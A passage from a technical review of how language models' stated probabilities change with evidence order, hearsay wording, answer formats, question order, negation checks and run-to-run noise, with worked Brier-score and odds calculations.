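| Mean of the two losses | 0.570 | 1.060 |
| Averaged forecast, 60% | 0.511 | 0.916 |
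| Gain from averaging | 0.059 | 0.144 |

Whatever the outcome, the averaged forecast scores better than the two orders do on average, though it never beats the better one. On the Brier score, the gain is the square of half the gap, which is 0.2² = 0.04 here but only 0.0012 for the 67% and 60% in the first cancer trial example. The gain is zero when the two orders agree, so *PACT* (2026) averages over permutations of a model's answer codes to measure how much bias remains after training.

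Chlon and colleagues measured the gain from averaging predictions over passage orders on 3,059 factual questions, each with 3 to 60 passages of evidence. They shuffled the passages only within limits set by their original ranking. Averaging reduced the log loss per token by 0.104 for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. This means the averaged prediction gave the correct text about 11% more probability per token than a typical single order for Qwen, but only about 1% more for Llama. In both models, the predictions differed more between orders when there were more passages. These are small models from 2024, and the tenfold difference between their results is a reason not to apply either figure to a current frontier model.

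Averaging predictions across orders can't fix an error that occurs in every order. Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 exam questions, arranging the worked examples in the prompt in 16 different orders. The model's averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of those the model was wrong in all 16 orders.

### Whether order effects are unavoidable

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) make the much stronger claim that the causal mask makes primacy mathematically unavoidable. They argue that early positions receive more total attention than late ones, so moving an item from first to last must change the output for at least some input.

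The theorem proves much less than the word "primacy" suggests. It defines primacy as any difference between the outputs for a sequence and its reverse, which would include recency. It sets no minimum size for this difference, so a shift of a millionth of a percentage point on a single prompt would be enough. It also assumes that the output depends on position as well as content, which is already close to the conclusion.

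The proof also has a gap. Its step showing that early positions receive more attention works only if later tokens, on average, attend equally to the two positions being compared. If every later token attended only to token 2, token 2 would receive more attention than token 1, and the proof's assumptions would still hold.

In the biology probe, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average order bias near zero, and Claude Opus 5 slightly favored later evidence. Both results are evidence against reading the theorem as a prediction of substantial primacy in practice. The GPT-5.6 Sol result doesn't refute the theorem, because order could still affect individual questions when the average bias is near zero. Wu, Guo and Yiu's own model tests don't show whether substantial primacy occurs in practice, since they moved an irrelevant number around the prompt instead of reordering evidence, and used models from the generation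 of GPT-4 and Claude 3.

Training can also make order effects very small without changing the causal mask. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), shuffling 20 observations barely changed the predictions of a causal transformer trained on Bayesian prediction problems, and the predictions stayed close to the correct answer. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models trained to predict people's choices. The order of earlier trials did not affect the models' predictions when it carried no information, but it did when each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

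Wu, Guo and Yiu also argue that removing order effects is impractical, because averaging over every order of n items takes n! runs, or 3,628,800 for ten items. Only exact averaging needs that many, and Wang and colleagues avoided it by changing the mask and the positions. Approximate averaging also takes far fewer runs. If the forecasts for different orders have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average of 25 random orders will typically be within about one point of the full average.

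Nothing in an ordinary transformer guarantees that the order of its input won't affect its answer. The size and direction of any effect have to be measured in the particular model.

### The model's own earlier numbers

Intermediate ratings create another way for order to affect the final answer, because each rating depends on which evidence came first and is part of the model's input when it produces that answer.

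Suppose a model's answer would be 67% in either order if it were asked only once, after both facts. When it is also asked after the first fact, its answer at that point is 80% if the fact is the recruitment news and 33% if it is the rival's approval. If the final answer then moves a tenth of the way from 67% toward the earlier number, it is 68.3% when the recruitment news comes first and 63.6% when the rival's approval does. The request for an intermediate rating has created a primacy effect of almost five points.

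The evidence for this route is indirect. Wu, Guo and Yiu found that irrelevant numbers in a prompt shifted older models' estimates, but the experimenters supplied those numbers. Falck and colleagues found that models' predictions drifted as the models continued a sequence, even without new information, and called this drift "introspective hallucinations". Those models were conditioning on data they had simulated, not on ratings they had given.

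A simple pull toward the earlier number also doesn't explain the criminal cases, where recency was stronger with intermediate ratings, rather than weaker. The model might instead be contrasting the new evidence with its earlier rating. An experimenter could test whether the number matters by changing the model's earlier answer in the conversation from 80% to 60%, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the final answer changes.

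## Wording, answer format and the order of questions

The probability a model gives can also change when the evidence stays in the same order but the experimenter phrases a fact differently, asks for the answer in another format, or asks another question first. Reordering evidence usually should not change the probability. It is harder to say how much these other changes should affect it, because a new phrasing often adds a little information.

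### The same sentence as fact and as hearsay

Jhang's hearsay experiment used short scenes taken from image captions. Each scene came with a hypothesis and two extra sentences that people had written, one to make the hypothesis more likely and one to make it less likely. The model first gave the probability of the hypothesis from the scene alone. In separate conversations, it gave the probability with one of the extra sentences added, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

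Jhang averages the rise after the supporting sentence and the fall after the weakening one. The starting probability cancels out, which leaves:

movement = ½ × (probability after supporting sentence − probability after weakening sentence)

If a model goes from 60% to 80% after one sentence and from 60% to 35% after the other, its movement is 22.5 points, the average of the 20-point and 25-point changes. With the "you learned" wording, movement ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 points across the 15 configurations. The "someone said" wording reduced movement by between about a tenth and just over a third in the 13 configurations with a clear hearsay effect. In the other two, gpt-oss-120b and the small Qwen3.5-4B, the two wordings gave nearly the same movement.

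The table shows the seven configurations for which Jhang also reports how often updates went the wrong way under each wording.

| Configuration | Movement, "you learned" (points) | Reduction with "someone said" (points) | Wrong-way updates, learned → said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 14.6% → 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% → 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% → 19.2% |
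| GPT-6.1-Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% → 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% → 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 6.2% → 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% → 7.9% |

Discounting alone doesn't explain the increase in wrong-way updates, but noise could produce part of it. When Jhang sent the same request twice, the two answers differed by 9.6 points on average for Qwen3-8B and 7.7 for OLMo-2. If hearsay shrinks a true update from 6 points to 4, noise of that size will push more of the measured updates below zero. This explanation works less well for GPT-6.1-Sol, whose repeated answers differed by only 2.3 points, although its increase was only about six more wrong-way updates out of 240.

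Some reversals are too large to be noise. One scene showed two college football players in a game, and the weakening sentence claimed that the players were all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B's answer fell from 80% to 0% when the claim was presented as something "learned", but rose to 100% when it was presented as something "someone said". An anonymous claim that contradicts the scene may look false, and a false objection could even count slightly in favour of the hypothesis. Jhang suggests, more generally, that speakers who bother to add "someone said" hint that they don't quite believe the claim.

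The effect of the wording also differed between models. In OLMo-2, hearsay wording cut the effect of supporting sentences from 14.4 points to 4.7 but didn't change the effect of weakening sentences. In GPT-6.1-Sol, most of the loss was in weakening sentences, whose effect fell from 24.7 points to 16.5. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. If it holds, no single correction factor for hearsay would work across models.

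### Why the right size of the update is unknown

The dataset includes only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, not the size of the change. The experiment can therefore show that a model's estimate moved in the wrong direction, but not that a 20-point update was too large or that a 5-point discount for hearsay was too small.

Facts that a prompt leaves out can change a probability considerably. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50%, and an extra sentence has a 25% chance of being true. The hypothesis is 80% likely if the sentence is true and 40% likely if it is false. Learning that the sentence is true then raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 80%.

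Now suppose someone says the sentence, and is three times as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false. The odds that it is true rise from 1:3 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. The hypothesis ends at 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%, so hearsay removes two thirds of the update. If the speaker is nine times as likely to say it when it is true, the hypothesis ends at 70% and hearsay removes one third. Most of the models lost less than a third. In this example, that would mean treating an unnamed "someone" as more than nine times as likely to say the sentence when it is true, but with different numbers the same discount could be too large.

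The comparison also covers only two phrases, and "you learned" is not neutral because it implies that the sentence is true. In the dataset's own validation, people judged about 9% of the sentences meant to weaken the hypothesis to support it instead, so some "wrong-way" updates are probably right.

### Rewordings that should change nothing

Other rewordings don't change the information, so they shouldn't change the probability. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of estimating a model's confidence in its answers to factual questions, using 11 language models. It measured robustness as 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across equivalent prompts. Most of the methods scored high.

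The score can be high even when the odds vary widely. Confidences of 93%, 96% and 99% under three wordings have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, which gives a score of 0.98, but the odds range from 13 to 99, a difference of 8.7 dB. The score also includes only prompts that led to an equivalent answer, so it leaves out any rewording that changes the answer itself.

A confidence estimate can be stable under rewording because it ignores the answer it is supposed to assess. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that uses the difficulty of each question but not the answer. It is almost perfectly calibrated on average, and it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 83% of the time. Its estimates are also perfectly stable, but they don't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Most of the real methods had a milder form of this fault, with confidence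 that held steady under rewording but barely changed when the meaning of the answer changed. A forecaster with the same fault would give 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, however the experimenter phrased them.

### Scales, round numbers and the ends of the range

The answer format determines which numbers a model can easily give. If it answers in steps of 0.1, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 is 1.8 dB and from 0.8 to 0.9 is 3.5 dB. In steps of five percentage points, moving from 50% to 55% is 0.9 dB, from 90% to 95% is 3.2 dB, and from 95% to 100% is infinite. A coarse scale therefore loses the most precision at the ends, where many models' answers fall. In Jhang's experiment, about 25% of GPT-6.1-Sol's single estimates and 39% of those from Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort were at most 5% or at least 95%.

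Both habits hide updates. A model that starts at 100% cannot go higher when supporting evidence arrives, and a model whose estimate moves from 78% to 82% may write "80%" both times. This could be why the stated probability stayed the same after 16% to 29% of the extra sentences for the two smallest models in the table, and after 7% to 15% for the other five. A model with these habits would look very stable in a test of reordering or rewording. Asking for several estimates at once makes extreme answers rarer, but it also has drawbacks.

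It is less clear whether the choice between a 0–1 and a 0–100 scale matters. Kim and Kang asked for probabilities from 0.0 to 1.0 in their main experiment and repeated it with a 0–100 scale. Their main result, that token probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text, appeared with both. This doesn't show that a model gives the same probability on each scale.

The wording of the question can also change which event the number refers to. "What is the probability that the trial will finish?" asks about the trial, while "How confident are you?" usually asks about the answer the model has just given. A model that assigns the trial a 20% chance of finishing should answer 20% to the first question but, if it has just said No, 80% to the second. An experimenter who switches between "probability" and "confidence" and finds a large difference may therefore have measured only this change of event.

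### Numbers, labels, bets and structured output

Formats can disagree even when they all ask about the same thing. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models about their answers to factual and mathematical questions in three ways:

- as a whole number from 0 to 100
- as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
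- as a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and bets, and 0.25 between labels and bets. A value of 1 means that the answers fall in the same order in both formats, and 0 means no relationship.

Part of the reason is that the numbers hardly varied, which limits any correlation. Of 15,000 numerical answers, 13,121 were 90 or higher. But the models' bets also contradicted their stated confidence. If p is the probability of being right, answering has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above two thirds, so a model that is at least 90% confident should always answer. Ghosh and colleagues found that the models passed in 26.8% of those cases. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters and the family dates from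 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current frontier models, though the betting test would be easy to repeat on them.

Software often needs the answer in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read directly. In a side experiment with 30 scenes, Jhang asked two older OpenAI models for the same set of weighted estimates, either on separate lines or as a bare JSON object. With JSON, GPT-4o mini's estimates moved about half as much in response to evidence, while GPT-4.1 mini's moved almost the same amount as before.

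The JSON prompt also ruled out any other text, which removed any reasoning the models would have written first. GPT-4o mini's average answer shrank from 175 tokens to 61. Losing that text may matter more than the JSON syntax, though GPT-4.1 mini lost even more text and its estimates moved no less. In the same experiment, asking for two to four sentences of reasoning before a single estimate reduced extreme answers from 13% to 9% in GPT-4o mini and from 18% to 11% in GPT-4.1 mini.

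### How the answer itself is written

A model's stated confidence in an answer supplied to it also depends on the form in which the answer is written. Kim and Kang gave five open models correct quiz answers in two accepted forms, the dataset's standard form and the first alternative on its list. On average, the models stated 11.4 points more confidence in the standard form, which was also much closer to how they would have written the answer themselves.

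For comparison, a right answer got 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The first figure comes from one of the four quiz datasets and the 5.6-point figure from a broader set, so the comparison is rough. Someone using a model to grade claims could therefore see a bigger difference between two names for the same thing than between a true claim and a false one. The same might happen to a forecast when a question uses a drug's brand name instead of its chemical name, but this experiment didn't include forecasts.

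The surrounding prompt can also change which format performs better. Kim and Kang measured how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one. This happened 70% of the time with written probabilities. With token probabilities, it happened 57% of the time when the experimenters read them after a bare question, and 76% when they read them after the prompt that had produced the answers. The better format clearly switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

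Most of this change came from adding an instruction to give only a short guess. Moving the word "Answer:" from the end of the user's turn to the start of the model's turn made little difference. Two prompts can therefore lead to opposite conclusions even when neither includes a request for confidence.

### When an earlier question changes a later answer

Language models can also show question-order effects. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this with a puzzle that psychologists had already given to people. A man and a woman work at a hospital. One is a doctor and the other a nurse, but the model isn't told which is which. The researchers ask the model for the probability that the man is the doctor. They then tell it that one of the two, for example the woman, recently performed surgery, and ask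 for the probability again.

The model also estimated what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses perform surgery. This question came at the start of half the conversations and at the end of the other half, with the same facts in both versions.

All 210 of Claude's final probabilities were exactly 100% when the likelihoods came first, compared with a median of 95% when they came last. Vitali and Banaji measure the effect with a rank correlation, which was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people. It measures how reliably one order gives higher answers than the other, not how much higher they are. Claude's correlation was large partly because its answers didn't vary at all when the likelihoods came first, even though its median differed by only five percentage points between the two orders.

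In this case the "biased" order may be the more coherent one. In at least 99% of the trials, the models said that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is true, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, and Bayes' rule gives 100%. Claude's answers matched its own likelihoods perfectly when those likelihoods were already in the conversation, and fell a little short when it had not yet stated them. An experimenter who wants the model's unprompted estimate should ask for it first. One who wants an estimate that fits the model's other numbers might prefer to ask for those numbers beforehand, though this only helps if they are right. (Some nurses do assist in surgery, and the people in the original study allowed for that.)

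Vitali and Banaji found the effect again in a second puzzle, about a pilot and a flight attendant. This time the order changed both models' answers but not people's.

### The QQ equality

Pairs of yes-or-no questions allow a stranger test. Psychologists who model judgment with the mathematics of quantum mechanics derived a prediction called the QQ equality (for "quantum question"). For two questions A and B, it says that q = 0, where:

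q = [P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes)] − [P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)]

The first bracket is the probability that the two answers differ when A comes first, and the second is the probability that they differ when B comes first. Each answer can depend on the order, but the probability that they differ must be the same in both orders.

The simplest version of the quantum model represents a person's state of mind as an arrow on a flat surface. Each question has a "yes" direction and a "no" direction at right angles to each other. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's direction. Once the person answers, the arrow turns to that direction.

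Suppose the "yes" direction for A is 30° from the arrow and the "yes" direction for B is 60° from it on the same side. If A comes first, the person says yes to A with probability cos² 30° = 75%. The arrow then sits on one of A's two directions, and each of those is 30° from the matching direction for B. The second answer therefore matches the first with probability 75% and differs with probability 25%. If B comes first, the angle between matching directions is the same, so the answers still differ 25% of the time and q is zero.

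Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, points out that the ordinary habit of sometimes repeating one's first answer gives the same result. The table compares the quantum example with a person who repeats their first answer 60% of the time and otherwise answers the second question afresh.

| | Yes to A: first → second | Yes to B: first → second | Answers differ, in either order |
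|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum model | 75% → 37.5% | 25% → 62.5% | 25% |
| Repeating 60% of the time | 75% → 45% | 25% → 55% | 25% |

Both processes have large order effects and both satisfy the equality, so passing the test doesn't show that a process is quantum. In people, the equality holds closely across 72 datasets, mostly national surveys. In the Clinton and Gore poll, 22.1% of respondents gave different answers to the two questions in one order and 22.5% did in the other. But simple repetition doesn't explain the human data well, because it predicts that the order effect grows with the difference between the two questions' initial yes rates, and the surveys show almost no such relationship.

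### An audit with nearly certain answers

Kang applied the test to one small open model, Qwen3-4B, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten were real survey pairs, three were copies with the names changed, and five were new. For each pair, Kang read the token probabilities for the answers to the first question, then placed each possible answer in the conversation in turn and read the probabilities for the answers to the second question. Multiplying the probability of a first answer by the probability of the second answer that follows it gives the probability of that combination.

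The model violated the equality on 13 pairs and satisfied it on 5. But for 17 of the 18 pairs, more than half of the probabilities Kang measured were above 99% or below 1%. When Kang retested 8 pairs and told the model to answer as a survey respondent in a given year, its answers stayed nearly certain for 7 of them.

With such answers, q can take almost no values except −1, 0 and 1, although averaging over different answer labels can produce values in between. If the model always says yes to both questions, the answers never differ and the equality holds. If the order changes a single answer from yes to no, the answers differ in one order but not in the other, and q jumps to 1 or −1. Near-certain answers can therefore satisfy the equality trivially, as Kang warns, but in this audit they more often went with large violations.

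A pair of questions can satisfy the equality trivially, despite a large order effect. For one pair, the model answered no to both questions when B came first. When A came first, it answered yes to both with a probability of 39% and no to both with 61%, an order effect of 39 points on each question. The pair still satisfied the equality because the answers to A and B matched each other in both orders.

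The answer labels also affected the results. For 13 of the pairs, the model had to answer A or B, and Kang tried both ways of assigning these letters to the survey's options. Swapping the letters changed the verdict for four pairs. For one pair from a 1997 survey, q was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so someone who tested only one could have explained the sign without noticing that it depended on the labels.

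A more basic problem with the comparison to surveys is that a survey percentage describes how a population divides between yes and no, while a token probability describes one model's next word. Kang advises checking that the probabilities are spread out before interpreting them, which seems right for any study that uses a model in place of survey respondents. A forecaster's answers to two unrelated questions should not depend on their order. The QQ equality is the wrong standard for forecasts, because a model can satisfy it even when the order changes its answers a lot.

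### A question and its negation

Negation is an extreme form of rewording. "Will the trial finish?" and "Will the trial fail to finish?" have opposite answers, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. A paraphrase should get the same probability as the original question. Researchers can run both checks without knowing the outcome, so they can already use questions about 2028.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a violation of consistency by how much money a trader could make from it. It treats the model's probabilities as prices in a market with a logarithmic payoff. A trader who moves a price from a to p earns ln(p/a) if the event happens and ln[(1 − p)/(1 − a)] if it doesn't. An ordinary bet can lose money, but inconsistent prices allow a bet that makes money whether or not the event happens.

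Say the model gives probability a to the event and b to its negation. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that they add up to 1. The total profit is then:

- ln[p² / (a(1 − b))] if the event happens
- ln[(1 − p)² / ((1 − a)b)] if it does not

Raising p increases the first amount and lowers the second, so the best guaranteed profit comes from the p that makes them equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives:

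guaranteed profit = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

For probabilities of 50% and 60%, the two square roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548. They add up to 0.995, which gives a profit of 0.010. The trader earns this profit by moving the prices to about 45% and 55%. If the two probabilities add up to 1, the square roots do too, and the profit is zero.

The measure is stricter near the ends of the scale. Probabilities of 89% and 1% add up to ten points away from 100%, as 50% and 60% do, but the profit is 0.057, more than five times as large. This is because a ten-point gap is wider in decibans near the ends. A 60% chance that the event won't happen implies a 40% chance that it will, which is 1.8 decibans from the stated 50%. A 1% chance that it won't happen implies a 99% chance that it will, which is 10.9 decibans from the stated 89%.

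The formula also works for paraphrases, with 1 − b as the probability for the second wording. In the cancer trial example, "will run to completion" got 67% and "will be completed" got 71%, which gives a profit of 0.002. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit is 0.01 or more, so this pair would pass.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini often gave inconsistent probabilities when a question was negated or paraphrased. On questions from forecasting sites, it failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks. On questions made from news articles, it failed 52% and 53%. The similar rates suggest that the word "not" wasn't the main problem. Any rewording may have been enough, or o1-mini might have failed nearly as often when asked the same question twice. Another language model wrote the negations and paraphrases, and an automated check removed the bad ones,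 but a few of the remaining pairs may not match exactly. These rates are a baseline from 2024, and a current forecaster could do much better.

Passing these checks is weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster who answers 50% to every question always passes both. Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, those with larger negation violations tended to have worse Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites (a correlation of 0.60) but better ones on news questions (−0.36).

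A check on conditional probabilities did much better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. It tests whether the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both. If the trial has a 50% chance of finishing, and the drug has a 60% chance of approval if it does, the chance of both should be 30%. Passing this check probably takes some grasp of how the events are connected, which negation doesn't test. But few models were tested, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so consistency may not itself improve the forecasts. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the trader's profit, the forecasts became more consistent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate.

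## Variation between identical runs

Run-to-run noise is the baseline for judging any difference between two evidence orders or wordings. For most current models, the probability typically varies by a few percentage points between identical runs, but on a minority of questions it can move from one end of the scale to the other.

### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of variation is sampling. The software picks tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, whose output looks random but follows entirely from its starting state. A number called a seed can set that state. With the same seed, model, prompt and arithmetic, a second run produces the same text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list things a seed cannot hold constant, such as a live web page, a database that has changed since the last run, or conditions on the provider's servers.

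Sampling can change only the digits if the model writes just a number, but if it reasons first, one early token can change the whole argument. In the cancer trial example, a reasoning trace that starts from how often late-stage trials finish may end at 75%, while one that starts from the rival drug may end at 55%. The traces can also converge, since both have the same evidence, so longer reasoning does not necessarily mean more noise.

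Web search adds another source of variation. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model research the same question independently. Each copy chooses its next search after reading the results of the last one, so their paths can diverge widely. Alur and colleagues found single runs unstable and attributed this to missed information, too much reliance on a wrong base rate, and occasional outliers from the model's own randomness. When two runs find different articles, they judge different evidence. Their disagreement is noise in the forecasting system as a whole, but it is weak evidence of how consistently the model judges a fixed set of facts.

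### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even at temperature zero, the token scores themselves can vary. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

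A provider's server handles many users' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with demand. For speed, the chip divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the last digits of a model's token scores depend on how many other people are using the service. This usually doesn't change the text, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that it can change the chosen token when the top two scores are close. *LLM-42* (2026) adds that the small differences carry through the model's layers and from one token to the next.

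Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the texts began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is good evidence that batching caused the variation, at least on that setup. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which the type and number of chips, and the precision of the arithmetic, also changed reasoning models' answers at temperature zero.

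Rounding can shift a forecast read from token probabilities even when the top token stays the same. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies these probability shifts directly instead of comparing finished texts.

### When the model itself changes

Providers sometimes replace the model behind a name. Fezzi collected forecasts for the cancer trials twice, about a week apart. Between the two collections, Google began serving Gemini 3.6 Flash to anyone who requested Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Gemini forecasts' AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen completed trial gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen stopped one, rose from 0.815 to 0.868. Someone who didn't check which version had answered could easily have put this down to noise or to a better prompt. (Fezzi also fixed some faults in the prompts and in the software that read the answers, so the new model may not deserve all the credit.)

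Averaging repeated runs doesn't solve this. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that averaging assumes the distribution of answers stays the same over time. Twenty runs in one afternoon measure only the variation within that afternoon. A forecaster who compares this month's estimate with last month's needs a measure of variation over a longer period.

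### Typical sizes, and what they leave out

Fezzi's six identical runs on 150 trials gave a median standard deviation of about two percentage points for every model, including Gemini, which ran at temperature zero. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the median is misleading because it falls between two very different groups of trials. The model gave the same forecast in every run on 43% of the trials, but its forecast jumped between 0 and 100 on 21%.

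The average forecast for a single trial can mislead in the same way. If three runs give 0% and three give 100%, the average is 50%, an answer the model never gave. A forecaster who saw only the average would think the model was unsure, when each run was certain. Web search could produce a milder version of this. If half the runs find a decisive article and answer 80%, and the other half miss it and answer 20%, the average is again 50%. Listing the individual answers shows the two clusters, which is a reason to check what differed between the runs in each.

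DeepSeek's jumps also affected results for the whole set of trials. Its AUC ranged from 0.723 to 0.798 across the six runs, compared with 0.928 to 0.945 for Claude Opus 5.5. One finding reversed between the two collections. In the first, DeepSeek ranked the trials whose results were posted most recently slightly better when the prompt left out the number of patients enrolled (0.710 against 0.686). In the second, it ranked them much worse without that number (0.682 against 0.781). Fezzi thinks the first result was most likely noise.

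Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) collected a larger set of repeated answers in *CFOs Meet LLMs*. They had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They wrote 6,075 prompts, one for each answer a real executive had given in a survey, and the model answered each prompt three times. About 96% of the variance in the model's answers was between prompts, and about 4% was between repeated answers to the same prompt. The standard deviation of the three answers to the same prompt averaged 2.2 points.

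These are ratings of optimism, not probabilities of events, and many of the prompts included the executive's own earlier ratings with an instruction to rely heavily on them. That probably made the answers steadier than ordinary forecasts would be. The average standard deviation of 2.2 points also hides differences between prompts. Given how widely the ratings were spread, 4% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Samples of three answers per prompt tend to understate the standard deviation a little, but the rest of the gap implies that answers to some prompts varied much more than answers to others.

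### Middling probabilities and the Bayesian sampler

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested the older models GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2. They asked for the probability of different kinds of weather on a random day in England and of political and social events, such as Greece leaving the European Union, and sent each prompt five times at temperature 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%. In each family, the larger model's answers varied less.

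People's repeated judgments have the same shape. Zhu and Griffiths explain both with the Bayesian sampler, a psychological model in which a person judges a probability from a few mental samples. Asked how likely rain is, the person imagines or remembers N days and counts the rainy ones, x. They don't report x/N directly, because a handful of samples is weak evidence, and instead combine the count with a prior:

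judgment = (x + β) / (N + 2β)

The prior acts like β extra rainy days and β extra dry ones, which pulls the judgment toward 50%. If θ is the underlying probability that each sample is rainy, then over many repetitions:

mean = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

variance = Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)²

The term θ(1 − θ) is largest at 50% and shrinks to zero at the ends, which produces the shape. With β = 1, the model predicts:

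| Underlying probability | Mean, 10 samples | SD, 10 samples | Mean, 100 samples | SD, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13 points | 50% | 5 points |
| 70% | 67% | 12 points | 70% | 4 points |
| 95% | 88% | 6 points | 94% | 2 points |

The pull toward 50% is a bias, so averaging many judgments would not remove it. It also makes related judgments inconsistent. The probability of A plus the probability of "B but not A" should equal the probability of "A or B". With ten samples and β = 1, the sum exceeds the judged probability of "A or B" by about 8 percentage points on average, because the prior enters the sum twice and the single judgment once. Zhu and Griffiths found deviations of this kind in all four language models.

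The shape alone is weak evidence for the sampler, because any set of answers that averages 98% has little room to vary on a scale that stops at 100%. A rival theory, in which random errors corrupt the samples and there is no prior, fits the language models' answers about as well. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian version because next-token prediction can be rewritten as Bayesian inference if the model treats its data as exchangeable. However, tests on models of the same generation found that they often didn't treat data this way. The number of samples is also hard to take literally for a current model, since a standard deviation of two points at 70% would require more than 500 of them.

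Still, the equations show that where the noise is largest depends on the scale. With 100 samples, the noise in percentage points is more than twice as large at 50% as at 95%. In decibans it is smaller at 50% (about 0.9 dB) than at 95% (about 1.7 dB). The model also allows for DeepSeek's jumps, since someone who draws a single sample and uses no prior can only answer 0 or 100.

The amount of noise is harder to compare between people and models than its shape. Zhu and Griffiths plot the human pattern but don't give a typical standard deviation for one person answering twice. In the survey that Graham and colleagues used, executives' ratings in the same quarter had an average standard deviation of 16.5 points, but this measures disagreement between people at different companies, who may have good reasons to differ. That figure therefore can't be compared with GPT-5.4's 2.2 points to judge whether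 the model is steadier than a person.

### What noise costs in accuracy

Suppose a model's forecast for a question averages m over many runs, and a single run gives m + e, where the error e averages zero and has variance v. If the outcome is y, the expected Brier score of a single run is:

E[(m + e − y)²] = (m − y)² + 2(m − y)E[e] + E[e²] = (m − y)² + v

The middle term is zero because the noise averages zero and doesn't depend on how the event turns out, so the noise adds exactly its variance to the score whether or not the event happens. A standard deviation of 0.02 adds 0.0004, one of 0.04 adds 0.0016, and one of 0.10 adds 0.010. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 on the cancer trials was 0.028, so ordinary noise of two to four percentage points matters very little compared with the choice of model.

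The Brier penalty from noise grows with the square of the noise's standard deviation, so a few highly variable forecasts can add more to the average score than many steady ones. Six forecasts that include both a 0 and a 100 have a sample variance between 0.10 and 0.30. If 21% of trials vary this much, they alone add between 0.02 and 0.06 to the average Brier score. Using DeepSeek's median standard deviation instead gives an estimate of only 0.0004. On the full set of trials, DeepSeek scored 0.038 worse than a constant forecast of 75%, so noise alone may explain why it did not beat the constant.

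The same formula can be reversed to estimate noise from published scores. On one set of questions, Alur and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.1140 for the mean of ten forecasts. A single forecast scored 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the variance, so these differences imply a standard deviation of 7 to 8 percentage points. Cao and colleagues measured about 4 points over five full reruns of their own search-based system. However, they averaged the standard deviations across questions, which gives the noisiest questions less weight than the Brier calculation does.

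The derivation covers only errors that change from run to run. A consistent order effect is part of m.

### Bias, information and noise

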